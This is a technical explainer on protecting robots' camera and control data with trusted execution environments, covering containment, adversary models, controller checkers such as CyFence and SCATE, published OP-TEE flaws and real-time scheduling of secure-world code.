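# Trusted execution environments on robots: containment, in-memory execution and secure wipe

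## The privacy promise, the robot's control loop and the trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer isolated by hardware so that the main operating system cannot read or change what runs there. Phones use TEEs to match fingerprints and guard payment keys, and cloud companies offer them to customers who do not want the company to see their data. Their use on robots is newer. A robot that tidies bedrooms or carries supplies around a hospital ward will sometimes film a person undressing, a box of medicine or an open letter. One proposed protection is to run the robot's perception and control in a TEE on the robot itself, hold the recordings only in volatile memory (which loses its contents some time after the power goes off), and erase them when the job is over.

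### The promise as an argument

The proposal amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Containment: task data never leaves a contained part of the robot.
2. Memory only: inside that part, task data exists only in volatile memory.
3. Erasure: the robot erases the task data when the task ends.
4. Verification: an outsider can verify the first three premises.

Therefore nobody can later obtain what the robot saw.

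"Task data" means everything the robot records or derives during a task. It includes video and sound, as well as the map of the room, the numerical features that a neural network computes from an image, and the log files. These last three count because a floor plan or a time-stamped note that the robot detected a person in the bed can reveal as much as a photograph.

If containment, memory-only execution and erasure all hold against everybody, the conclusion follows without verification. Verification lets the householder check the other three premises instead of relying on the manufacturer's word. Containment cannot mean that nothing leaves the protected environment, because a robot that uses camera images to decide where to put its hand must send its motors commands derived from those images. Any real design therefore has a boundary interface, a defined set of outputs that may leave, and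 the containment premise must mean that nothing else does.

### The example: twenty minutes in a bedroom

The example used throughout is a home robot that tidies a bedroom for 20 minutes. It has one colour camera, a motor loop that runs 1,000 times a second, and an onboard computer with the published specifications of NVIDIA's Jetson T5000, a computing module for robots. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists the module's memory as 128 GB, with a bandwidth of 273 GB/s. The video sizes below assume uncompressed frames at three bytes per pixel.

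| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the task | 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) |
| Camera | 1280 by 720 pixels, 30 frames a second |
| One frame | about 2.8 MB |
| Raw video | about 83 MB a second |
| Raw video over the whole task | 36,000 frames, about 99.5 GB |
| Motor loop | 1,000 cycles a second, 1.2 million in all |
| Memory | 128 GB at 273 GB/s |

The camera uses about 0.03% of the memory bandwidth, so moving the images adds almost no load. All the frames of the tidy-up would fit uncompressed in the computer's memory at once if the rest of the software could run in about 28 GB. A robot could therefore, in principle, keep a complete recording without ever writing to a disk. The T5000 module has no built-in drive, although it supports one, and NVIDIA's developer kit comes with a 1 TB drive installed.

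### The control loop, and why it runs on the robot

A control loop is the repeated cycle in which a robot reads its sensors, computes a command and drives its motors. Roboticists call a program that turns what the robot senses into actions a policy. Robots often run several control loops at once, in layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers in Helix 02, the system that controls the company's humanoid robot. The bottom layer is a small neural network that keeps the robot balanced by reading the joint state and body motion and sending commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. Above it, a larger network takes in data from the cameras, touch sensors and joints, and sets target positions for the joints 200 times a second. The top layer interprets the scene and instructions given in words, and selects the next step. In the earlier version, described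 in Figure's *Helix*, the top layer was an onboard vision-language model that ran 7 to 9 times a second.

The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) finds similar time ranges across the field: milliseconds for control, tens of milliseconds for policies and seconds for deliberation. Each layer has a deadline, after which its computation is no longer useful. For the bedroom robot's motor loop, the deadline is one millisecond. In Helix 02, the layer with the tightest deadline reads no camera images. They go to higher layers, which have more time. This makes it easier to protect the images without upsetting the robot's balance, but the bottom layer's data still needs some protection, because 20 minutes of joint readings would show where the robot walked and what it reached for.

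The motor loop has to run on the robot because network delays are too long. The same survey puts the average round trip to a cloud server at about 100 milliseconds, or 100 motor cycles, and adds that occasional long delays and dropped connections make the cloud unsuitable for fast feedback. Even a server in the next room would be too slow over Wi-Fi. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) assumes a base delay of 2.5 milliseconds, or 2.5 motor cycles, for each transfer over Wi-Fi 7, the newest and fastest Wi-Fi link it models.

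For the policy, though, timing favors a nearby server over the robot's own computer. A policy commonly produces a batch of actions in one call, and the robot works through the batch before it needs another. Jiang and colleagues calculated that π0, a widely used policy, needs at best 53 milliseconds per call on the Jetson Thor, the computer built around the T5000. On a consumer graphics card it needs at best 31 milliseconds, and the card is still faster after adding the Wi-Fi delay. These are theoretical limits, and a well-tuned real implementation reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) measured a nearby server over Wi-Fi 7 and found it up to about three times faster than the Jetson. They also cite earlier work in which running the policy on the robot cut battery life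 by up to 45%.

The onboard computer is also too slow for some policies. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open policies on the Jetson Thor in *VLA-HWBench*, without optional optimisations, and one call took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds. Ten of the 19 configurations produced actions as fast as the benchmark's simulated robot used them, one every 50 milliseconds. Optimisation made the two policies they tuned much faster, one of them by a factor of about seven.

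Xu and colleagues give two reasons to keep the policy on a home robot: wireless coverage is unreliable, and camera images must not go to a remote server. According to the textbook-style overview *Physical AI* (2026), task reasoning can often be remote, while action checking, motor control and timeout handling may have to stay local, which is roughly the division the timings suggest. For the bedroom robot, then, onboard perception is largely a privacy decision, and it reduces speed and battery life. A manufacturer could instead put a server in the hall cupboard. The contained part would then consist of two machines and a radio link, and each premise would have to hold for all of it.

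### What a trusted execution environment provides

In *Trusted execution environments*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes its definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) from an industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium. Under this definition, a TEE gives a level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, or add to, remove or alter either that data or the code that runs there. Programs inside the TEE can reach information outside it, but not the reverse.

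Several mechanisms work together to produce this:

- Isolation is the barrier itself. The processor and the memory hardware block any attempt from outside to read or write the protected region.
- A root of trust is a component or key that the rest of the system has to take as given. On the Jetson Thor, one such key is a 256-bit secret that the robot's maker burns into fuses in the chip, where software cannot read it.
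- Secure boot starts from the root of trust and checks each piece of software before running it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, describes the result as a chain of trust that runs from the hardware through the operating system to the applications.
- Sealed storage encrypts data under a key that only the right device, running the right software, can recover. A copy of the encrypted file is useless on another machine.
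- Attestation is a signed statement by the device's hardware about which software it has loaded, and the verification premise leans on it heavily.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. It includes the program inside the TEE, because a TEE would shield a program that uploads the bedroom video just as well as one that deletes it. The ICO warns that a TEE protects data during the computation but does not make the output private unless the code inside is written to do so.

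### Four kinds, and which of them robots have

Arm TrustZone divides a processor into a secure world and a normal world, which runs the main operating system. NVIDIA supplies a TrustZone system for its Jetson computers and describes it in *OP-TEE*. During start-up, the bootloader reserves a region of memory for OP-TEE, a small operating system in the secure world. When an ordinary program needs something done in the secure world, it calls a library, which passes the request through the Linux driver to a monitor. The monitor passes it to OP-TEE, which runs the right trusted application, and the result returns along the same path. A trusted application never starts this exchange itself. Each move of the processor between worlds, called a world switch, takes time.

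A process enclave is smaller in scope. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let an application set aside a private region of its memory that the operating system cannot read, though the operating system still decides when the application runs. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) support confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole guest operating system and everything in it from the software that hosts it. A separate security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), stores keys and records what the computer loaded at start-up. It is a small dedicated microcontroller, unsuitable for running a robot's vision software.

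Robot computers mostly have TrustZone. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of trusted execution environments for AI agents, edge devices are far more likely to offer TrustZone-class hardware than server-grade confidential virtual machines. *CyFence* (2025), a design for protecting the controllers of physical machines, uses TrustZone because Arm processors are so common in embedded devices. The paper also notes that the hardware only separates the secure state from the non-secure state, so software in the secure world has to keep trusted applications apart from each other.

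The other kinds are missing or weaker on the bedroom robot's own computer. SGX belongs to Intel processors, and the Jetson has an Arm one. The question posted as *Enabling CCA on NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor with Neoverse-V3AE CPU* cites Arm's documents, according to which this processor core supports Arm CCA only if the chip's designer wires one hardware signal a certain way. In *How to Modify RME Register Values and the LEGACYTZEN Signal*, a user read the relevant register on a Thor board and found the feature off. NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors have a confidential mode, but according to a reply in the forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, it seems to be unsupported on Thor. Forum posts are weak evidence, and a later chip or firmware release could change what is supported. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes a software TPM that runs within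 OP-TEE, so on a Jetson that relies on it, the TPM's security depends on TrustZone.

### Who the adversary is

"Nobody" is a large word in the conclusion, and the people it covers have very different powers.

- A remote intruder comes in over the network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in the robot's software, and never touches the machine.
- Malicious software already runs on the robot, in the worst case with full control of the main operating system. It may have come with an app or an update, or a remote intruder may have installed it.
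- A thief has the robot and no password, but has tools and time, and can take out a drive or attach probes to the memory chips.
- The owner has the robot, the passwords and all the time in the world. Owners count as adversaries whenever the robot films somebody else, such as a guest, a partner, a cleaner or a patient.
- The manufacturer writes the software, signs the updates and usually controls the keys.

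A defence against one attacker may do nothing against another. According to NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption*, the Jetson Thor by default encrypts what it writes to its memory chips, to defeat anyone who snoops on the hardware. This hinders a thief with probes but not malicious software, because the memory controller decrypts the data when the software reads it. TrustZone's barrier between worlds is meant to stop that software. Neither feature restrains a manufacturer that holds the signing key for trusted applications, since it can sign a new one that behaves differently. The ICO notes that anyone who relies on a TEE must also trust its manufacturer's keys.

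Each premise therefore needs a named adversary, and the privacy promise holds only against adversaries that containment, in-memory execution and erasure all cover. Suppose the bedroom robot's containment holds against malicious software and a thief, but its erasure leaves traces that a thief could read from the chips. The promise then holds only against the malicious software, however good the containment is. Verification also needs a named adversary, most likely the manufacturer or the owner, because they are best placed to fake the evidence.

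## What isolation guarantees for a control loop

Testing the containment premise requires an exact definition. Take a named set of hardware and software in the robot as the contained part, and a named adversary who controls some or all of the rest. Containment holds against that adversary if three conditions are true throughout the task:

- Confidentiality of data: the adversary learns nothing about the task data beyond what the boundary interface lets out.
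- Integrity of code: the adversary cannot change the program in the contained part, or the settings and stored values it works from.
- Exclusive control of sensors and motors: only the contained part can read the protected sensors and command the motors.

For privacy, the goal is confidentiality. Integrity supports it because malicious software that can rewrite the contained program can make it upload the video. Exclusive control of the camera also supports it, because if the main operating system can read the camera, malicious software there can get the video without attacking the contained program. Exclusive control of the motors matters mainly for safety, but it also affects privacy because whoever steers the robot chooses what it films.

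A system can have some of these properties and lack the others, so two makers could truthfully advertise "TEE-protected control" while protecting different things. Suppose the bedroom robot's maker puts a small program in the secure world that blocks dangerous motor commands, and gives only the secure world access to the motors. Linux, in the normal world, still runs the camera and the neural network. Malicious software that takes over Linux cannot alter the safety program or swing the arm at anyone, but it can copy all 36,000 frames. A rival maker keeps the camera and the vision software in the secure world and leaves the motors to Linux. The same malicious software now has no access to the frames, but it can send the motors dangerous commands.

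### The whole controller, or only a checker

A designer can put the entire controller in the secure world, from sensor reading to motor command. Alternatively, the designer can leave the controller in the normal world and put only a small checker in the secure world to inspect the controller's output.

*CyFence* isolates a checker instead of the whole controller, for reasons that apply to other designs too. Isolating the whole controller would make the trusted computing base larger and harder to verify, especially when the controller uses machine learning. Control software also needs updates, and any procedure that writes new code into secure memory gives an attacker another way in. A checker can stay small and change rarely. It can also work with different controllers, because it checks the machine's behavior regardless of how the controller reached its decision.

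Leaving a controller in the normal world weakens privacy, because an intruder there can see its input data. This hardly matters for a car's brakes, where the data shows how much a wheel is slipping. It matters more for the bedroom robot, whose policy takes in video of the bedroom. That policy is also the kind of machine-learned program that is hardest to verify, so there is a strong engineering argument for keeping it out of the secure world and an equally strong privacy argument for putting it in.

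A designer could divide the software by layer. The fastest layer of a system like Helix 02 reads no images, so it could stay in the normal world under a checker while the layers that read images run in the secure world. That would leave the joint readings exposed and put the largest, least verifiable programs in the trusted computing base.

### How CyFence checks a controller

CyFence assumes an attacker who can run code in the controller. The attacker may change the controller's settings, its setpoint (the value it is trying to reach) or its output. Against this, the design adds three components in the secure state:

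1. A data layer reads the sensors before the controller does, in every cycle. It stores those readings and the parameters that the engineers chose at design time, out of the controller's reach.
2. An output validator checks that the controller delivered its result on time and that the machine is behaving as the physics predicts.
3. A recovery policy takes over if either check fails.

The physical check relies on a result from control theory. In a stable, linear control loop whose properties do not change over time, the distance from the setpoint stays within an envelope that shrinks exponentially. CyFence computes the envelope as

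bounds(t) = setpoint ± e^(−ωξt)

where t is time, ω is the loop's natural frequency (roughly, how fast it responds) and ξ is its damping (how quickly its oscillations die out). The allowed distance starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. Engineers know ω and ξ at design time, so the secure state can store both. A neural-network policy comes with no such envelope, which means that this particular check would suit the bedroom robot's motor loop better than its policy.

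The experiment used an anti-lock brake controller designed to hold wheel slip, a measure of how much the wheel skids, at 0.12. The researchers simulated one wheel and a quarter of the car's mass, and tampered with each of the three controller gains, the setpoint and the output at five strengths. CyFence detected all 25 attacks, in 0.176 to 0.88 seconds. For three of the setpoint attacks, they also simulated braking from 35 to 5 metres a second. When CyFence detected an attack, the recovery policy switched to a second, untouched controller.

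| Setpoint | Detection time | Braking distance without CyFence | With CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

The strongest attack would have added almost 28 metres to the stopping distance, and CyFence cut that to one metre. The weakest attack took longest to detect but did almost no harm. An attack that stays inside the envelope goes undetected, which *CyFence* accepts because the brakes still work properly. That argument is reasonable for brakes, which only need to behave stably, but it works poorly for a home robot, whose arm could move smoothly and stably to a drawer that the owner told it to leave shut.

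Recovery is also easier in a car, because stopping is nearly always the right response. For more complex machines such as collaborative robots, the paper suggests shutting them down.

The researchers only simulated the attacks, but they measured the overhead on a real microcontroller board with TrustZone. The two world switches took 12 microseconds together. The check took 490 microseconds with a standard mathematics library, or 15 with a table of precomputed values. The total was 502 or 27 microseconds in a braking cycle of 5,000. In the bedroom robot's 1,000-microsecond motor cycle, the slower version would take half the cycle if it ran at the same speed, and missing deadlines is itself dangerous.

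### Checking commands on working robots

*Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (Hasan and Mohan, 2019) presents Contego-TEE, a checker for robots that run Linux. The implementation uses a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with OP-TEE in the secure world. When a control program sends a command to a motor, a Linux kernel component intercepts it and passes it to the checker. The checker looks up whether the program may use that motor, compares the command with the sensor readings, and counts how many commands the program has sent in the current period. It can replace a bad command with a safe one, or drop it so that the motor continues with the last good command.

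The test vehicle was a small wheeled rover following a line on the floor. Hasan and Mohan derived three rules from the manufacturer's control code: steer right if the line sensor reads below −2,500, left if it reads above 2,500, and otherwise go straight. They then planted malicious code that switched off one motor partway through. Without Contego-TEE, the rover stopped following the line, but with it the rover kept going. In another test, the malicious code sent a burst of speed-up commands, and the checker let through only one per 200-millisecond period.

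In 10,000 trials, the checker added about 20 milliseconds to the control program's running time on average and 43 at most. Hasan and Mohan conclude that this set-up suits control loops that run at 15 cycles a second or slower. The bedroom robot's motor loop runs at 1,000 cycles a second, well above that limit.

Contego-TEE also does not fully guarantee exclusive control of the motors. Linux cannot access the checker, but the component that intercepts the commands is part of the Linux kernel. An attacker who can rewrite the kernel could remove that component and send commands straight to the motors. To prevent this, the hardware would have to reserve the motor connection for the secure world.

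The delays led to a second design, SCATE, which checks only some of the commands. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, found that one switch between Linux and OP-TEE took about 66 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi. Their rover sent four commands in each 200-millisecond cycle, and with all four checked, the cycle's work took 261 milliseconds. SCATE chooses which commands to check at random each time, so an attacker cannot know which ones will go unchecked.

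SCATE chooses which commands to check at random, with some choices more likely than others. It models this as a game in which the designer commits to a set of probabilities and the attacker, knowing them, picks the most damaging response. If a robot sends three commands per cycle and has time to check two, the designer might check one of the three possible pairs half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The attacker can tamper with any combination of the three commands, including none or all, which gives eight options. The designer weights each command by importance, and a linear program finds the probabilities that serve the designer best against the attacker's best response.

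Hasan and Mohan ran 1,000 trials of SCATE on each of four platforms. The table shows how many control cycles it took to detect the attack and how much processor time it saved compared with checking every command.

| Platform | Attack | Commands checked | Mean delay | 99th percentile | Processor time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | One wheel set too fast | 2 of 4 | 1 | 3 | 38% |
| Quadcopter controller | Wrong signal to one propeller | 2 of 5 | 2 | 8 | 47% |
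| Robot arm | Wrong angle on the return movement | 2 of 4 | 3 | 12 | 30% |
| Syringe pump | Too much fluid | 3 of 7 | 2 | 8 | 43% |

Checking everything made all four controllers miss their deadlines, while SCATE kept all four within them. SCATE still used 1.5 to 3.2 times as much processor time as no checking. The attacks were ones the checker had rules for, and the design assumes the checker never makes a mistake, so the detection delays show how long a known attack can go unseen, not how many unknown attacks SCATE would catch.

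SCATE protects its checker in the secure world but does not give it exclusive control. Hasan and Mohan acknowledge that an attacker can still replace the unchecked commands with false ones. They argue that physical inertia gives the checker time to step in, since a drone does not drop to the ground at once when its propellers stop. This argument is harder to apply to the syringe pump, because its 300-millisecond cycle means that a delay of eight cycles lasts 2.4 seconds, and nobody can take back fluid that is already in the patient.

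The same objection rules out random checking at a privacy boundary. A robot can correct a bad motor command in the next cycle, but it cannot retrieve a video frame that has left the house, so a checker at that boundary has to inspect everything that crosses it. For motor commands, Hasan and Mohan suggest reducing the overhead of full inspection by collecting several commands and switching worlds once for the whole batch.

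### Protected data can still be false

Isolation protects data once it enters the contained part, but it doesn't ensure that the data was true when it arrived. CyFence, for instance, treats readings from the vehicle's internal network as true. If those readings are false, its checker will compare the brakes with a situation that does not exist.

Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, demonstrated the problem on a real robot arm using ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for passing messages between a robot's programs. They turned on ROS 2's security features, which authenticate and encrypt messages. Malicious software with ordinary user rights could still make the arm do one thing and report another, and the false reports arrived properly authenticated and encrypted. The security features correctly showed who sent each message and that nobody had altered it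 on the way, but the reports were falsified before those protections were applied.

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose starting the protection at the sensor. A secure chip or TEE there would sign each measurement as the sensor takes it, with a counter that only goes up, so that malicious software could neither forge a reading nor replay an old one. This would stop an attacker who has only software, but it would do little against the robot's owner, who could hold a photograph of an empty bed in front of the camera and get a validly signed image.

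The bedroom video can stay confidential even if half the robot's sensor readings are wrong, but accuracy still matters to the privacy promise in two ways. A robot may use its sensors to make privacy decisions, such as switching off the camera when someone starts to undress, and a false reading could keep it filming. Verification also requires accurate data if an outsider relies on the robot's own account of where it went and what it did.

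### Flaws in the secure world's own software

Everything so far assumes that the secure world keeps attackers out. But its software has bugs like any other, and a single bug there can break all three parts of containment at once. Enough flaws in TrustZone systems have been published that Cerdeira and colleagues surveyed them. *Qualcomm Trusted Application Emulation for Fuzzing Testing* (2025), which summarises their work, points out that a survey like this covers only known vulnerabilities and may miss new kinds of attack.

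Contego-TEE and SCATE both used OP-TEE, and NVIDIA supplies it for the bedroom robot's computer. Several flaws in OP-TEE were published in 2026, each with a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

- According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33317* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, missing checks in a trusted application that handles cryptographic keys could disclose memory it should have kept private. The entry rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10, and an attacker needs only a low-privilege account on the device.
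- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40257* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an off-by-one error in the code for SHA-3, a standard way of computing a digital fingerprint of data. The error can corrupt all the secure kernel's memory beyond a certain point. It affects only versions built to use the processor's special SHA-3 instructions.
- CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-71968*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, concerns the program that loads trusted applications. An attacker who can load a signed trusted application can use the flaw to corrupt the secure kernel's memory.
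- OSV's *CVE-2026-71969* (2026) describes a flaw in RSA encryption that lets a malicious trusted application corrupt memory in the secure world. The entry rates it 8.4.

Malicious software in Linux can exploit the key-handling flaw. Exploiting the loader and RSA flaws requires control of a trusted application, so the attacker would probably be the manufacturer or someone who has obtained its signing key. OP-TEE's developers have fixed all four flaws, but an affected robot remains vulnerable until its maker ships the update. Whether a robot was ever affected depends on its OP-TEE version and build settings.

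An attacker who has the robot can also target the software that runs at start-up. NVD's *CVE-2026-24154*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in NVIDIA's start-up software that could let someone with physical access run their own code and obtain information. The affected hardware includes the T5000, the bedroom robot's module, when it runs version 38.2 of NVIDIA's Linux. *Security Advisory Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux*, from ONEKEY, a company that tests device software, describes a flaw in the same start-up stage that lets an attacker bypass secure boot on the Xavier, Orin and Thor series.

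In both entries, the thief gains control of the normal world and can then call trusted applications as the robot's own software would, but neither entry describes a hole in the barrier between the worlds. Calling those applications may be enough to expose data. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) reports that the same start-up stage left a trusted application called nvluks enabled, which might lead to information disclosure. On the older Xavier and Orin computers, NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* describes an insecure default setting that could expose encrypted data on devices that share a machine ID.

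Mitchell (2026), in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto*, reports that researchers at Ledger connected a laptop to a switched-off Android phone with a MediaTek processor and broke its basic security within 45 seconds, before Android had started. They recovered the PIN and decrypted the storage. Ledger sells hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, so it benefits when phones look unsafe, but it demonstrated the attack on an actual phone.

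The usual reply is to shrink the trusted computing base, and the OP-TEE cases support it. The flaws were in a hash function, a key store, a program loader and an encryption routine, and a simple motor checker could do without several of these. INCIBE likewise advises anyone who cannot update to turn off the SHA-3 instructions as a stopgap. A stronger reply is formal verification, a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires. Researchers published such a proof in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A verified kernel can also keep programs inside the protected environment apart from each other, so that a fault in one does not expose the rest. Apple's Secure Exclaves are a commercial attempt at similar compartments.

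This reply works better for a checker than for a privacy system. A motor checker can be a few rules and a table of bounds, small enough for someone to read in full. To keep the bedroom video confidential, the protected environment has to hold the camera driver, the vision software and the policy. A verified kernel could stop a bug in the vision software from spreading to the encryption keys or the rest of the secure world, but the images would still be exposed because the vision software has to process them.

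## Whether protected code runs on time

A robot's vision program could meet all three conditions for containment and still never run. In most TEEs, the main operating system decides when protected code gets the processor, so an adversary who controls that system can stop the code from running. These TEEs lack a guarantee of availability, which means that protected code gets the processor time and device access it needs, by the time it needs them, even if everything outside is hostile.

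*Optimized Trusted Execution for Hard Real-Time Applications on COTS Processors* (Mukherjee, Mishra and colleagues, 2019) explains that OP-TEE has no process scheduler of its own, so Linux's scheduler decides when its threads run. Malicious software in control of Linux can therefore starve a trusted application of processor time without breaking into it. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes other attacks on protected programs that depend on Linux for files and memory. A compromised Linux can kill the program, or delay fetching a page of memory or answering a request to read a file.

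This is tolerable on a phone, where the worst outcome is usually a failed payment. McKelvey School of Engineering's *Zhang lab takes on cyber-physical system hackers* quotes the computer scientist Ning Zhang contrasting a blocked credit card with a car that needs its brakes at 80 miles an hour. The bedroom robot is slower, but if its arm is moving at half a metre a second and the stop command arrives 100 milliseconds late, the arm travels another five centimetres.

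Availability also matters for privacy, because the wipe happens only if the secure world gets to run. If Linux decides when that is, malicious software can postpone the wipe indefinitely. The software still cannot read the frames in secure memory, but they remain there after the task ends, and a thief may find them.

### What a world switch costs

Real-time engineers describe a control loop as a periodic task with three numbers. C is its worst-case execution time, T is its period, and D is its deadline, counted from the start of each period. In the simplest case D equals T. The share of the processor that the task needs, its utilisation, is C/T. If the task calls the secure world once per period, the processor has to switch worlds twice, and each switch takes a time s. The utilisation of all the tasks on one processor core is then

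U = Σ (C + 2s)/T

Suppose the bedroom robot's motor loop needs 200 microseconds of computation in each one-millisecond period, with two switches of 20 microseconds each. The switches raise the loop's utilisation from 20% to 24%.

Tasks cannot all meet their deadlines if U exceeds 100%, and they may miss some even when U is lower. Mukherjee and colleagues use a standard test for systems that give priority to the task with the shortest period. A set of n independent tasks will meet all its deadlines if U is at most n(2^(1/n) − 1), which is 100% for one task, 83% for two and about 69% for a large number. Some sets above this bound also meet their deadlines, but the test cannot guarantee it. If the motor loop uses 24% of a core, a second task on that core could safely use up to about 58%.

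Measured switching times vary widely. Mukherjee and colleagues timed OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3B. A program must open a session with a trusted application before calling it, and setting up and closing the session took 18,500 microseconds. A call within an open session took 250 microseconds. *MiniTEE* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2020) describes a much smaller secure-world system built for real-time use. The six steps of a call took a total of about 115 microseconds on a 667 MHz processor. The table applies these times, and the 12 microseconds from the *CyFence* test, to the illustrative motor loop.

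| System | Switching cost per call | Utilisation of the motor loop |
|---|---|---|
| No secure world | 0 µs | 20% |
| CyFence's microcontroller | 12 µs | 21% |
| Illustration above | 40 µs | 24% |
| MiniTEE | 115 µs | 31% |
| OP-TEE, session already open | 250 µs | 45% |
| OP-TEE, new session for every call | 18,750 µs | 1,895% |

The Jetson Thor is much faster than any of these boards, so its maker would have to measure the delay again. The comparison still shows that how a program uses the secure world can matter more than the hardware. On the Raspberry Pi, a motor loop that opens a session for every call is far too slow, but one that opens a session before the arm moves and keeps it open is fast enough. There is good reason to distrust any single figure, though, because Hasan and Mohan report 66 milliseconds for one switch on a Raspberry Pi 3, which would be too slow even with the session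 kept open.

Mukherjee and colleagues argue against keeping every session open, because secure memory on their board was scarce and idle sessions would tie up processor cores. They propose fusing the protected parts of two tasks, so that both share one session. In their example, two tasks that take 8 and 10 time units separately take 15 together. The fused task runs at the shorter of the two periods, T₁, and includes the slower task's work only when it is due. For both tasks to meet their deadlines, a full run has to fit inside every period T₂ of the slower task, which holds if

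2T₁ − gcd(T₁, T₂) ≤ T₂

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Periods of 2 and 4 milliseconds pass, and periods of 3 and 4 fail. In a test with randomly generated task sets on the Raspberry Pi's four cores, fusing raised the share that fitted from 21% to 48% at the heaviest load. It also weakened the separation between the fused tasks, since one task's data could remain in the processor's cache while the next one ran. Clearing the cache between them took 22 microseconds.

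MiniTEE's main contribution is a known limit on delay, which it achieves by passing messages through fixed 32-byte slots and allowing only one task's message in the request area at a time. In a test with a three-axis control system, the control task's worst response time was 2.53 milliseconds, compared with 20.64 milliseconds with OP-TEE. But each call still starts in the normal world, where an intruder could prevent it.

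### When the secure world stops the clock

The reverse problem occurs when the secure world holds the processor for too long. Some security services have to run without interruption, because malicious software could otherwise alter data halfway through a check. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects small real-time operating systems, which keep time by counting regular timer interrupts, or ticks. While a secure service blocks interrupts, the hardware can hold only one pending tick. If k ticks fall due in that time, the operating system loses k − 1 of them, and its clock is behind from then on.

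On an Arm microcontroller, checking 256 KB of program memory for an attestation made the clock lose 238 milliseconds under one operating system and 202 under another. Installing a 128 KB software patch made it lose about 2.9 seconds under either. The lost time disturbs motors because the controller runs late but calculates as if it were on time. In one experiment, a single 19-millisecond freeze made a position controller miss a cycle, and the motor strayed off course by up to 3.2 degrees.

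The secure world can fix this by counting the ticks and correcting the operating system's timing records before it hands back the processor. This took 118 lines of code for one operating system and 280 for another, and the motors then behaved as if no freeze had happened. Joia Neto and colleagues point out that a correct clock does not make an overloaded schedule feasible. A one-millisecond motor loop on the same core would still miss more than 200 cycles during such an attestation. The bedroom robot should therefore run its long checks before the arm starts moving, or on another core.

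### Taking the schedule away from Linux

A faster switch to the secure world does not help if Linux never makes the switch. In *RT-TEE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) modified OP-TEE so that the secure world controls the processor's time. They describe the mechanisms again in *Demo*, a short 2023 paper. The design needs hardware that can block Linux from accessing chosen devices, a clock that software cannot alter, and a secure timer. When the timer runs out, the hardware interrupts Linux and returns the processor to the trusted software.

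The scheduler has two layers. The top layer divides processor time between the two worlds, and a second scheduler in each world chooses which of that world's tasks to run. Only the top layer and the secure world's scheduler belong to the trusted computing base. Linux keeps its own large, complicated scheduler, but an attacker who corrupts it can affect only Linux's share of processor time.

A motor command can also be ready on time but arrive late because Linux is keeping the connection to the motor busy. RT-TEE checks the device address and settings in every request, and limits how long an untrusted task can occupy a device. To avoid moving large drivers into the secure world, the researchers record the messages a driver normally exchanges with its device and replay them when a protected task needs it. *Real-time Availability in Safety-Critical Cyber-physical Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues,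 2024) describes handling requests that need a full-featured driver by running the driver in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach.

The researchers evaluated RT-TEE on a rover and a plane in simulation, and on a quadcopter in simulation and in the air. The 2023 demonstration used a simulator and recorded flight data. In it, an attacker in control of Linux used the power-saving settings to halve the processor's clock speed while a drone was working out its position. Halving the speed roughly doubles C and s in the formula above, so a core at 24% goes to 48%, which is still within its capacity, while a core at 60% would need 120%. With standard OP-TEE, the drone's path deviated by more than three metres at some points, enough to hit machinery in the factory hall. RT-TEE blocked the change of speed while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

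RT-TEE is hard to reuse. According to the notes published with its code, the replay drivers work only on the hardware used in the research, and the one example provided reads a barometer. *Mr-TEE* (Van Eyck, Trimech and colleagues, 2023) also put a real-time scheduler in the secure world, and added a way for both worlds to share devices. The scheduling added at most 1.88% overhead on an Arm processor. Van Eyck's *Keeping safety-critical programs alive when Linux isn't able to* presented the version built into OP-TEE, which is meant to keep safety programs running on time when Linux crashes or an attacker fully controls it.

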